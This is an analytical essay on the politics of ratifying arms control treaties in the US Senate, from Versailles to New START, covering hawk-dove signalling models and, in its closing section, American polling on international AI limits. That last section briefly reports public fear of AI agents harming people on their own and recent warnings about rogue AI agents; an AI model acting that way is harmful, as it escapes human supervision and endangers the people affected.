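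The United States Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations* reports that on 19 November 1919 the treaty lost 39 to 55 with Lodge's reservations and 38 to 53 without them. President Woodrow Wilson's supporters voted against the first version, Lodge's supporters against the second, and the irreconcilables against both. If hardly anyone voted yes twice, more than 70 of the 96 senators, well above two-thirds, were willing to accept the treaty in some form.

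Many senators wanted to keep trying, and that same day the Senate voted 63 to 30 to reconsider the defeat of the version with reservations (Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 130*). In March 1920 some Democrats defied Wilson, and that version won a majority of 49 to 35 but fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

Wilson rejected the reservations, although Putnam noted that Britain and France would have accepted them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*, he thought the reservations would weaken the League and force him to reopen negotiations. He told Democrats that the reservation to Article 10 amounted to nullifying the treaty.

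President Profiles' *The treaty fight in the united states 1919 1920* attributes Wilson's stubbornness to his severe stroke in October 1919, and argues that a healthy Wilson would almost certainly have found a compromise. That seems generous, because he was already refusing to consider any changes when he brought the treaty to the Senate in July, saying, "The Senate must take its medicine."

Wilson's reading of the reservation was reasonable, because a promise to defend other countries is worth much less if Congress can decide each time whether to keep it. Lodge objected to Article 10 because he also took it to be a real commitment. The two men hated each other, but they also had a serious disagreement about whether the United States should make that promise at all.

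Wilson said he would turn the 1920 election into a "solemn referendum" on the League. Warren Harding, a Republican member of Lodge's committee, won easily, although voters were also judging many other issues. In 1921 the Senate approved a separate peace with Germany that left out the League.

### Chemical weapons, 1996–1997

*An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) compares two popular arms treaties that President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, asked a Republican Senate to approve in the 1990s. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, in 1997 and rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. Republicans held 55 seats both times.

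The chemical weapons treaty should have been easy to approve. Republican administrations had negotiated it, and the Joint Chiefs and the American chemical industry supported it. American law already required the government to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the treaty mostly required other countries to do the same.

Clinton's officials therefore took approval for granted, and crises in Bosnia, Haiti and Somalia occupied much of their time. Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, organised the opposition. A small think tank run by Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official, sent out many briefings arguing that the treaty was expensive and impossible to verify. Then Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president and a former supporter of the treaty, wrote to the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, to express doubts. Many Republicans did not want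 to give the president a success so close to an election, and Clinton withdrew the treaty in September 1996, days before the scheduled vote.

Clinton tried much harder the next year. He called for ratification in his State of the Union address, and his national security team argued for the treaty in newspapers, on television and in private meetings with senators. The chemical manufacturers lobbied undecided senators. Richard Lugar, a respected Republican, quietly worked to persuade his colleagues.

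Supporters also commissioned a poll, which found very strong support for the treaty across the political spectrum. The public had probably favoured it all along, but Republican senators could now see how political opponents might use a no vote against them. Some openly worried that rejecting the treaty would mark their party as "in favor of poison gas". Helms reportedly dropped some of his demands because of the poll, although he still won concessions on matters such as the organisation of the State Department. Dole and Lott came to support the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997.

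Bower concludes that presidential leadership is usually decisive. It clearly mattered here, because Clinton was campaigning harder than he had in September for the same treaty. But the election was also over, and the treaty was about to come into force without the United States, which would have hurt American chemical companies. The military also did not want to keep the weapons, and seven months of campaigning could not have achieved as much if it had.

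### The test ban, 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have permanently banned all nuclear explosions, however small. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996. He sent it to the Senate a year later, but Helms held it in committee for two years. Among other things, Helms wanted Clinton to first submit the Kyoto Protocol, a climate agreement, along with changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, presumably so that the Senate could reject them.

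In the spring of 1999 Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona and a few other Republicans quietly began recruiting colleagues to vote against the test ban. By the end of September they had 42 firm votes, eight more than they needed to defeat it. Democrats, unaware of this, had spent the summer publicly demanding a vote, and Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota was threatening to hold up other Senate business until the treaty got one.

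On 30 September Lott offered Senate Democrats a vote within days, with very little debate and almost no chance to amend the treaty. The White House advised them to refuse, but they accepted the next day. After demanding a vote for months, they would have looked foolish turning one down. They also hoped that some Republicans would be afraid to vote against a popular treaty. Even if the treaty failed, Democrats thought they could use the defeat in the 2000 election.

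Within a week, the treaty's supporters knew they would lose. Sixty-two senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. But the Senate had adopted the timetable by unanimous consent, so any senator could block a change. Opponents would accept a delay only if Clinton promised in writing not to seek a vote again during his presidency, and he refused.

Lott needed a majority to bring the treaty back to the floor, so the 45 Democrats could still have stopped him with the help of only five or six of the Republicans who had asked for a delay. Every Republican voted with Lott, including four who then voted for the treaty. John Warner, a Republican who had organised the letter, explained that senators should not have to challenge their own leader. On 13 October the treaty lost by 48 to 51.

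Party loyalty therefore had its greatest effect on the procedural vote. Conservatives had attacked Lott for supporting the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, and he did not want to face that again. Republicans had also impeached Clinton less than a year earlier and failed to remove him from office, so few of them wanted to help him.

Bower thinks Clinton's neglect doomed the treaty. Clinton had done little to promote it before October and had put no senior official in charge of winning votes. But his staff had kept quiet because they thought Republicans would need a long private negotiation before they could support the treaty, as they had over chemical weapons. They also thought a loud presidential campaign would turn the issue into a partisan fight. Senate Democrats then forced that fight anyway.

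### Doubts about the treaty itself

Opponents of the test ban had serious objections. They doubted that weapons would remain reliable for decades without tests. They also worried that another country could set off explosions too small for the treaty's monitoring stations to detect, while the United States strictly obeyed the ban.

The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories made these worries more credible. In early 1998 they endorsed the government's $4.5-billion-a-year programme for maintaining warheads without tests, but in October 1999 they told the Senate Armed Services Committee that they were less sure of it. They may have learned something in between, or they may have been honest about the limits of what they knew. Either way, senators looking for a reason to vote no could now cite the people responsible for the weapons.

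Supporters replied that the United States had a huge lead and would benefit from freezing every country's progress. The treaty would also give it monitoring data from countries it could not otherwise enter. Thirty-two Nobel laureates in physics said they were confident that the existing warheads could remain reliable. No president resumed explosive nuclear testing in the 25 years after the vote, which suggests that at least some of the opponents' fears were exaggerated. But a president who stops testing voluntarily can start again if a warhead develops a problem. A permanent treaty would have made that much harder, so some senators who could accept the halt had reason to oppose making it permanent.

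American negotiators had wanted terms that might have reassured these senators, including an escape clause after ten years and permission for very small tests. They dropped these terms under pressure from other governments. Any version of the treaty that won over more Republicans might therefore have lost support abroad.

It is hard to judge from the votes how much these doubts mattered. In a model by Kreps and colleagues, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory can vote exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such motive. The letter asking for a delay is better evidence. Some of the 24 Republicans who signed it opposed the treaty but wanted to spare the country a public defeat, while others had not had time to decide. A longer debate might have changed some votes, but the treaty needed 19 more to reach 67.

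Strong support in a poll also does not show that a treaty is good. People who favour a ban on nuclear tests have usually not considered whether anyone could detect a small underground explosion. One reason to have the Senate examine treaties is that somebody needs to consider such questions.

### Climate, 1997

Senators can also reject a limit before negotiators have agreed on it. In July 1997, as governments prepared to meet in Kyoto to set limits on greenhouse gases, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. They also opposed any that limited emissions from developed countries unless developing countries, including China, accepted limits in the same period.

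The resolution had no legal force. By Schelling's argument about tied hands, it might even have helped the American negotiators. But developing countries still refused to accept limits, and the Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, set them only for developed countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

The unanimous vote probably overstated the Senate's hostility to a climate treaty, because a senator who wanted one could support the resolution as an instruction to negotiate a better deal. But the vote left Clinton with no hope of ratification once the other governments had refused such a deal, since any senator who voted for the protocol would have had to abandon a condition they had publicly supported.

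### Majorities that senators can ignore

Senators who oppose a popular treaty often face little danger from voters. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported it. But 52 percent had heard only a little about the treaty and 31 percent had heard nothing, as Kreps and colleagues report. Many of the people counted as supporters were probably reacting to the pollster's description, and few were likely to remember how their senators voted.

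Suppose 70 percent of a state's voters favour a treaty and 20 percent oppose it. If one supporter in a hundred would turn against a senator for voting no, the senator would lose 0.7 percent of the electorate by doing so. If one opponent in ten would turn against the senator for voting yes, a yes vote would lose 2 percent. A senator who cared only about re-election would vote no, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

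The pressure can be even stronger inside a party. Committed activists provide money and volunteers, and they are more likely than most people to vote in the primary elections that choose a party's candidates. In 1999 conservative activists and broadcasters told Republican voters that the test ban threatened the country's security and independence. Far more of the public supported the treaty than opposed it, but its advocates could not make Republican senators fear those supporters in the same way.

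Some Democrats expected the defeat of the test ban to hurt Republicans at the next election. When William Roth, a Delaware Republican facing re-election, voted against it, Senator Joe Biden said, "Bingo! That's $200,000 worth of ads" (quoted by Jeong). Roth did lose in 2000, but his opponent was the state's sitting governor, so his loss is weak evidence that the treaty vote hurt him. Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for president, used the test ban in his first television advertisement of the campaign, but other issues soon dominated the campaign.

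Jeong tested more carefully whether senators follow opinion in their own states. National polls interview too few people in most states to measure opinion there directly, so Jeong used three polls from late 2010 to estimate how support for New START varied with sex, race, age, education and the political character of a state. Jeong then combined these patterns with census figures to estimate support in each state. Estimated support ranged from about 57 percent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 percent in Hawaii and Connecticut.

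Once Jeong accounted for how conservative each senator was, knowing opinion in the state barely helped predict the senator's vote. But states where support was weaker tended to elect more conservative senators. Jeong found a similar pattern for the test ban, though the link between state opinion and senators' ideology was weaker. Jeong concludes that public opinion influences treaty votes indirectly, because voters choose senators who broadly share their views.

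This is probably right about the differences between states, but it describes a weak form of representation. By Jeong's estimates, New START had majority support in every state, so all 26 senators who voted against it went against most of their constituents. Voters may have chosen these senators for their views on taxes or abortion. A conservative senator can therefore share the general outlook of the state's voters and still vote against what they want on arms control.

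Republican voters also did not clearly follow their leaders on New START. In mid-November 2010, Kyl announced his doubts about a quick vote. In CNN polls, support among Republicans fell from 59 percent just before his statement to 50 percent in December, but Jeong found that the change could easily be due to chance. Even at 50 percent, Republican voters were considerably more favourable to the treaty than Republican senators were.

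The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26, six votes more than it needed, with thirteen Republicans in favour. A few weeks earlier, when Kyl's announcement seemed to have killed the treaty, The American Conservative's *Foreign Policy Still Does Not Flow From The Will of the People* had prematurely blamed its defeat on the greater intensity and organisation of its opponents. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, according to the Stimson Center, as did former secretaries of state and defence from both parties. Obama had also promised a good deal of money for the American arsenal. The Republicans who voted no cited verification, missile defence and the state of the arsenal.

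Low salience even helped New START in 2010. Kingston Reif, writing for an arms control advocacy group, argues that Republican senators could mostly vote as they pleased because the treaty never became a political issue outside Washington. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that holding the vote after the November elections and before the new Congress met gave a few moderate Republicans enough cover to break with their party. A treaty that voters ignore is easy to oppose, but senators outside the president's party also risk less by supporting it. That lower risk helped New START because most of the country's military and diplomatic experts already supported the treaty.

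## Which presidents can get arms control ratified, and at what price?

In March 2003 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a nuclear arms treaty that President George W. Bush had signed with Russia. In 2010 President Barack Obama sent the Senate a fairly similar treaty and promised tens of billions of dollars for the nuclear arsenal, but 26 senators voted against the treaty.

People often explain such differences with the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had a long record as an anti-communist, so few Americans could call him naive when he visited Beijing in 1972 and began to repair relations with its communist government. If the saying is right, hawks who want to accept limits are in the best position to do so.

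### Why people trust a hawk who compromises

Presidents see intelligence reports and hear from experts, while voters mostly have to take a president's word that a rival will keep an agreement. A dove would probably want the agreement anyway, so voters learn little from a dove's support for it. A hawk normally prefers confrontation, so voters can infer that a hawk who proposes restraint has good reasons.

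Hawks may also have more to gain from compromise. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, modelled two states that are at first unsure whether they can cooperate and try to find out over two rounds. Later scholars take from this work that trying diplomacy moves a hawkish party, but not a dovish one, closer to the political centre, which may appeal to the typical voter.

A hawkish image also helps at elections. In *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, Friedman (2022) found that voters associate hawkish positions with strong leadership, though not with decency or compassion. The advantage remained after he accounted for how closely candidates' policies matched what voters wanted, so a candidate can gain by being more hawkish than voters are. This is a problem for a movement whose proposal has majority support, because some of those supporters may still prefer a president who sounds unlikely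 to adopt it.

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested the hawk's advantage with survey experiments. Mattes and Weeks describe one of them in *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020). In April and May 2017, 1,200 American adults read about an imaginary president in 2027 who had a dispute with China in the Arctic. The story randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that the president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises to improve relations, and the rest read that the president changed nothing.

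Withdrawing the troops raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points but of a hawk by only 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the United States, they punished both presidents, but the dove much more. If China responded in a friendly way, they rewarded the hawk but still penalized the dove. When a hawk withdrew the troops, respondents were more confident that the decision served the national interest and more likely to see the president as a moderate.

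Even the hawk lost public support at first, although polls usually find large majorities for arms control. But this president gave something up without getting a promise in return, whereas a treaty binds both sides, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much voters would punish a president for a mutual limit. Its respondents had also just read about the policy, while most Americans had heard little or nothing about New START before the Senate voted on it. The difference between the penalties for hawks and doves is more useful than the size of either one.

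Public support also depends on who leads the rival country. Mattes and Weeks report in Good Authority that 1,455 people surveyed in November 2019 were less willing to support reconciliation with a country led by a hawk, because they doubted it would honour a deal.

### What a senator can learn from a president's signature

Most senators, like most voters, are not experts on missiles or inspections. Kreps and colleagues built a mathematical model of how senators decide on a treaty. It includes three American politicians: a president who negotiates the treaty, a pivotal senator whose vote decides whether it passes, and an endorser who can vouch for it. The endorser is a legislator with expert knowledge, often from the armed services or foreign relations committee, whose support reassures colleagues that an agreement is safe. Of the three, only the pivotal senator doesn't know whether the rival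 will comply.

Each politician judges the country's position by the same formula:

U = (1 − m_D) + g · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

- U is how good the politician thinks the outcome is.
- m_D is the share of the country's resources that goes to its military, from 0 to 1. The first part of the formula, 1 − m_D, is what remains for everything else.
- m_F is the share that the foreign rival spends on its own military.
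- The fraction m_D / (m_D + m_F) is how much the country gets of whatever the two states are competing for, such as influence.
- g is how much the politician values that prize compared with spending at home. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

The rival will carry out its side of a treaty in a good state of the world but will keep spending as before in a bad one.

Suppose the leading power spends 30 percent of its resources on its military and the rival spends 10 percent. The leading power then gets 75 percent of the prize. A treaty would halve both sides' military spending, and the rival will not agree to anything less. If both sides comply, the leading power still gets 75 percent and saves 15 percent of its resources. If the rival cheats, the leading power's share falls to 60 percent.

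| Politician | g | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Pivotal senator | 2.0 | 2.20 | 2.35 | 2.05 |
| Hawkish president | 2.4 | 2.50 | 2.65 | 2.29 |

The senator, the hawkish president and the dovish president all prefer the treaty if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the senator and the hawkish president would rather have no treaty, but the dovish president is still slightly better off with one because the savings outweigh the lost advantage. A hawkish president who knew that the rival would cheat would never sign, so when a hawkish president does sign, the senator can conclude that the treaty is safe.

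The dovish president would sign whether the rival was going to comply or cheat, so the senator learns nothing from the signature. The senator gains 0.15 if the rival complies and loses 0.15 if it cheats, and should approve the treaty only if compliance is more likely than not. This problem arises even if the president is honest, because the two politicians disagree about how much an advantage over the rival is worth.

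Being hawkish helps a president get arms control ratified only up to a point. The saying that only Nixon could go to China leaves out hawks who never wanted an agreement. A president who is hawkish enough will refuse even the smallest cuts that the rival would accept, leaving no treaty to ratify.

### Why a bought endorsement can still inform

If the rival would accept smaller cuts, a dovish president could propose cuts small enough for a hawkish endorser to support, and the treaty would certainly pass. A treaty with deeper cuts and no endorsement might be rejected. In the model, the pivotal senator has to reject some of these unendorsed treaties, including some good ones, because otherwise a dovish president would have no reason to avoid proposing them when the rival was about to cheat.

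The president can instead offer the endorser a side payment. This is usually more military spending on something the treaty does not cover, because an expert's judgment on nuclear safety would not be very convincing if it were given in exchange for an unrelated project such as a bridge. The extra concessions that a dovish president must make are called the ratification premium.

Senators can learn from an endorsement even when the president has paid for it, provided they know the endorser and can see the payment. The endorser demands a larger payment for a dangerous treaty than for a safe one. Suppose the endorser's g is 3, and the endorser belongs to the other party and would gain 0.20 politically from the president's defeat. If the rival will comply, the treaty is worth 0.15 to the endorser, so a payment of 0.05 is enough. If the rival will cheat, the endorser loses 0.30 from the treaty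 and needs a payment of 0.50. In the formal proof by Kreps and colleagues, the senator rejects a treaty when the payment is so large that the endorser would have accepted it even if the rival were going to cheat.

The president also saves money by dealing with the expert. An honest president who tried to persuade an uninformed senator directly would have to offer more than a president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to offer.

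For a dovish president, the best package usually contains the cuts that a politician whose hawkishness is halfway between the president's and the endorser's would choose. If the endorser would accept even deeper cuts without getting anything in return, the president does not need to offer anything. If the endorser is extremely hawkish or partisan, the president may do better to refuse the endorser's demands and risk losing the vote.

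The argument depends on the pivotal senator making a difficult inference. A large concession to an endorser might mean that the treaty is unsafe, that the endorser is unusually hawkish, or that the endorser's party badly wants the president to fail. Senators know their colleagues better than outsiders do, but they can still misread a concession, especially if part of it is a private promise.

Polarisation raises the premium. Suppose the pivotal senator in the example also belongs to the other party and would gain 0.10 from defeating the president. The senator will now vote yes only if they think the chance of compliance is above 83 percent, rather than 50 percent. A more partisan endorser also demands more in return for support. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to make more presidents look like doves to the Senate, reduce the cuts they can get approved, and tempt them to use executive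 agreements instead of treaties.

The model treats the rival as passive. Under the Schelling conjecture, a president could point to the endorser's demands to win more concessions from the rival instead of making concessions at home. Kreps and colleagues accept that presidents sometimes bring important senators into the talks for this purpose, but an endorser can always ask for more after the president has signed. A rival might also refuse to cut its own weapons once it sees what the president has promised the endorser. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia seems to have objected when Carter and Obama made such promises.

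### Nixon and Carter

A simple count shows only a weak advantage for hawkish presidents. Of the 15 major arms control agreements with Moscow since 1945, Republican presidents signed nine and the Senate approved them all, while Democrats signed six and the Senate approved four. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Kreps and colleagues therefore used two pairs of treaties to examine what presidents had to offer in exchange for votes.

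Nixon signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, in May 1972. They limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Democrats held 55 of the 100 Senate seats, and critics objected that the Soviet Union would keep more launchers. But by January the administration was already hearing that no more than 20 senators would vote no.

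The Joint Chiefs of Staff made a last-minute demand for new weapons, and Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber. He conceded little by agreeing. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later described these as things the administration was "determined to do anyway", and Nixon had requested extra money for Trident before he finished the negotiations.

Nixon then turned to the Senate's hawks. His aide Alexander Haig expected trouble from right-wing Republicans but thought they had "nowhere else to go". The most important hawk was Henry Jackson, a Democrat. The White House backed his amendment calling for equal limits in the next agreement, and in return he accepted SALT I's unequal limits for the time being. Part of what Nixon conceded to win support for SALT I would therefore constrain whoever negotiated SALT II.

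Jimmy Carter said in his inaugural address that he wanted to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Early in his presidency he cancelled the B-1 bomber, which his secretary of state thought made him look soft on defence. When he signed SALT II in June 1979, opponents said the treaty would worsen the imbalances his cuts had created. One of his officials had already warned that he needed to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

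Carter won the Joint Chiefs' support fairly easily, but he had trouble finding an endorser. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The administration next tried Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaties. Baker was considering running for president in 1980, and two White House aides predicted that he would demand "a huge and well-publicized price". He came out against the arms treaty in June.

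The White House then concentrated on Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose colleagues trusted him on military matters. Nunn said he could support SALT II if Carter spent much more on defence. Carter had asked for a 3 percent increase after inflation, and Nunn and two colleagues wanted at least 4 to 5 percent. On a $100 billion defence budget, annual growth of 4 percent instead of 3 would add $1 billion in the first year and nearly $6 billion in the fifth.

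Unlike Nixon, Carter did not want to spend this money. It was more than the Pentagon had requested, inflation was high, and he worried about appearing to buy votes. Three dovish senators had also urged him not to make up for the treaty by adding weapons it did not cover. He made some concessions in October and announced an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December. Carter later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to get promises out of him.

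By then the treaty was in trouble for other reasons. In August a public row had broken out over a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which raised doubts about American intelligence and delayed the Senate's hearings. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty by 9 to 6 in November. But Carter withdrew it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December.

Kreps and colleagues argue that Carter came close to winning ratification with a higher military budget before events made the Soviet Union look too dangerous. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist whose book they cite, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty in mid to late August. That may be right, but nobody can check it. As late as 17 December, Nunn and 18 other senators complained in a letter to Carter that the country was still slipping behind militarily, so the higher budget had not yet satisfied even Nunn, the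 senator it was meant for.

Nunn also fits the model imperfectly. By a measure of senators' voting records, he was slightly more dovish than the pivotal senator, and the model predicts that such an endorser will support a safe treaty without getting anything in return. But the measure covers votes on every subject, and Nunn may well have been more hawkish on defence than on other issues.

### Bush and Obama

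Bush's 2002 agreement with Russia, the Moscow Treaty, required each country to reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it as "flimsy" a treaty as the Senate had ever considered. It had no inspection system of its own and relied on the one from START I, a 1991 treaty. The administration replied that relations with Russia were good and that it had already committed $1 billion to help secure Russia's dismantled weapons. The Senate voted 50 to 45 against Kerry's attempt to strengthen verification. No senator then voted against the treaty, because doves preferred a modest limit to none and hawks trusted Bush.

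New START, which Obama signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads. Its cuts were in some ways smaller than they looked, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Like the Moscow Treaty, it did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed. Obama's officials expected the Senate to approve it easily.

But Obama had said he wanted a world without nuclear weapons, and several Republicans thought this made him a poor negotiator. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999, believed that Obama had given Russia everything to announce an arms deal. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in the White House, thought that Bush could have told senators to trust him, but they "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could".

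Obama needed at least nine Republican votes, and Republicans were relying on Kyl to negotiate for them. When Obama submitted the treaty in May, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Officials contacted Kyl at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. In mid-November Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured the Senate in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defences.

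Kyl withdrew his support that month, but Obama kept the offer open and won the endorsement of another conservative, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Obama also had help from outside the Senate, including from secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents. The final vote was 71 to 26.

| Agreement | President | What the president added | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | New submarine and bomber, which the administration already wanted | 88–2 |
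| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Defence increase of about 4 percent instead of 3 | Carter withdrew it |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Very little | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear arsenal | 71–26 |

The comparisons are suggestive, but the presidents' reputations were not the only difference. Détente was beginning in 1972 and falling apart in 1979. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, between the Senate's votes on Bush's treaty and Obama's. New START also gave senators a new inspection system to argue about, because START I had expired. Still, the private bargaining over both Democratic treaties closely resembles what the model predicts. Nunn, in particular, said publicly what he wanted in return for his vote.

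### Less of one weapon and more of another

Arms control treaties limit particular weapons or activities, so a government can still spend more on others, and the ratification premium encourages it to do so. When an endorser thinks a treaty cuts too much, the obvious remedy is to build up something the treaty doesn't limit until the overall reduction is small enough for the endorser to accept. Kennedy's 1963 promise to keep testing nuclear weapons underground worked in a similar way.

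Only part of Obama's $85 billion should count as the cost of New START, because he agreed that the arsenal needed modernising and would have spent some of the money anyway. According to Kreps and colleagues, he promised more than he preferred to spend, but nobody can say how much more. Even with the extra spending, a dove could reasonably think the treaty was worth it, because it capped Russian forces and brought back inspections that had lapsed in December 2009.

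In the model, a very dovish president can sign a treaty with deeper cuts than a moderately dovish one and still end up with higher total military spending, which is not what disarmament campaigners usually have in mind. Voters are more likely to hear about the treaty than about the payments made to get it ratified, so the president keeps a dovish image and the next Democrat faces the same suspicion.

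### Before or after an election

Elections affected both the price of New START and the timing of the vote. Kerry, who by then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, postponed the vote from the summer because of Republican opposition. Republicans then made large gains in the November elections, and Obama added the last $4.1 billion. The old Senate could still meet until January, in what Americans call a lame-duck session, and Obama got his vote during that session, after the campaign was over and before the new Republican senators arrived.

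*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* uses historical evidence and estimates of senators' ideological positions to argue that polarisation and elections best explain the opposition to New START. It regards that opposition as neither unusual nor simply ideological. The December vote fits this account but isn't a clean test, because by then Obama had also raised his offer and recruited more endorsers. The chemical weapons treaty likewise passed only after the 1996 election, but by then Clinton had also campaigned harder for it.

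Presidents may plan around this problem. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* cites research suggesting that dovish leaders pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls and can risk losing some support.

### Leaders who do not face voters

Most research on the hawk's advantage concerns elected leaders. But most serious international rivalries include at least one government that voters can't remove. In an article published in autumn 2025, Goldfien points out that Mikhail Gorbachev was a dove who pursued dovish policies, and that he did at least as much as Ronald Reagan to end the Cold War.

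To end a rivalry, a leader has to want a settlement and be able to get it accepted at home. Doves are more likely to want one, while hawks are better at persuading a doubtful public. Goldfien argues that persuasion matters most where leaders face competitive elections, so hawks have the advantage there. An autocrat can mostly ignore the public's doubts, so a dovish one is free to pursue a settlement.

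Many autocrats have to satisfy generals or party officials, but Goldfien argues that these people usually know a lot about foreign affairs and may even supply the leader's information. A hawk's endorsement of peace helps people who can't judge the situation for themselves, so it is less useful to these officials.

This also affects which leaders the other side wants to deal with. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred right-wing leaders because they could do what the left only talked about. A foreign government worries less about whether an autocrat can carry out an agreement, so it looks for an autocrat who sincerely wants the agreement.

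Goldfien tests the argument on two rivalries. In the American–Soviet case, public approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose when he began to deal with Moscow. Gorbachev replaced the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and surrounded himself with people who favoured cooperation, apparently without worrying how the Soviet public would see this. In July 1986 Nixon visited him and advised him to settle with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president. Gorbachev needed little persuading, and after Reagan's death he wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Reagan saw Gorbachev as a different kind of Soviet leader, and Goldfien found no sign that Reagan feared Soviet public opinion would block a deal.

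The other case is the peace between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin, a former paramilitary leader whom *Time* called a "superhawk", became Israel's prime minister in 1977. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had been proposing peace since soon after he took power in 1970. He flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, while his security forces broke up student protests at home, and continued after several of his foreign ministers resigned. Begin agreed to return the occupied Sinai Peninsula. Many Israelis reasoned that if even Begin would accept this, there must be no alternative. Just before parliament voted on the Camp David accords of 1978, 75 percent of Israelis supported them. Sadat had found Begin exasperating to negotiate with, but he thought only a strong Israeli leader could make peace.

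Goldfien chose these cases because they differ in other important ways. Egypt and Israel shared a border and disputed territory, but the superpowers did not. Soviet power was declining relative to American power, whereas Egypt had been catching up with Israel. These factors can't easily explain why both rivalries ended. But both cases are successes, and both pair an elected hawk with an unelected dove. Without failures or other pairings for comparison, the two cases can't show how much this combination improves the odds of ending a rivalry. Goldfien suggests that future researchers examine all international rivalries, of which some datasets list more than a hundred.

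Some evidence also suggests that elected doves can do better abroad than this theory implies. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a dove with a hawkish opposition at home has more bargaining power, because a foreign rival will offer concessions to keep the dove in office. The two arguments are compatible, since a rival might offer a dove better terms and still expect a hawk to get the agreement approved more easily.

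The treatment of autocracies is more doubtful. Even if generals and party officials fully understand foreign affairs, they can have their own reasons to oppose a limit. Gorbachev did not have to face voters, which let him make bold offers, but he still allowed Soviet nuclear tests to resume in the 1980s under pressure from his military.

Goldfien's subject is also better relations between rivals, which need not involve binding limits. He concludes that ending the current rivalries with Russia and China may take a fairly hawkish Western leader, but that the rise of a dove in Moscow or Beijing could matter just as much. American voters can influence only the choice of their own leader.

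## What do people say about international limits on AI?

Americans have never voted on a treaty to limit artificial intelligence, so surveys are the main evidence of whether they would support one. Large majorities worry about AI, want their government to regulate it and want its development to slow. Many of the same people want the United States to stay ahead of China. Most also favour some kinds of international agreement, but pollsters usually describe these in a sentence or two, without the details that a Senate debate would bring out.

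Fear of AI, support for domestic rules and support for a treaty are different opinions, and evidence of one can be mistaken for evidence of another. Someone who is frightened of AI may still oppose a treaty because they expect China to break it, and people who want strict American rules may not want foreigners to help write them.

### Worry and domestic rules

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. When they had to choose, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, doing harm on their own. A treaty that controls who can use powerful systems might satisfy people who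 mainly fear misuse, while people who fear the systems themselves have more reason to want a limit on building them.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found similar unease in a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Sixty-four percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

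Both polls came soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figures. But 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and that share had barely changed since March.

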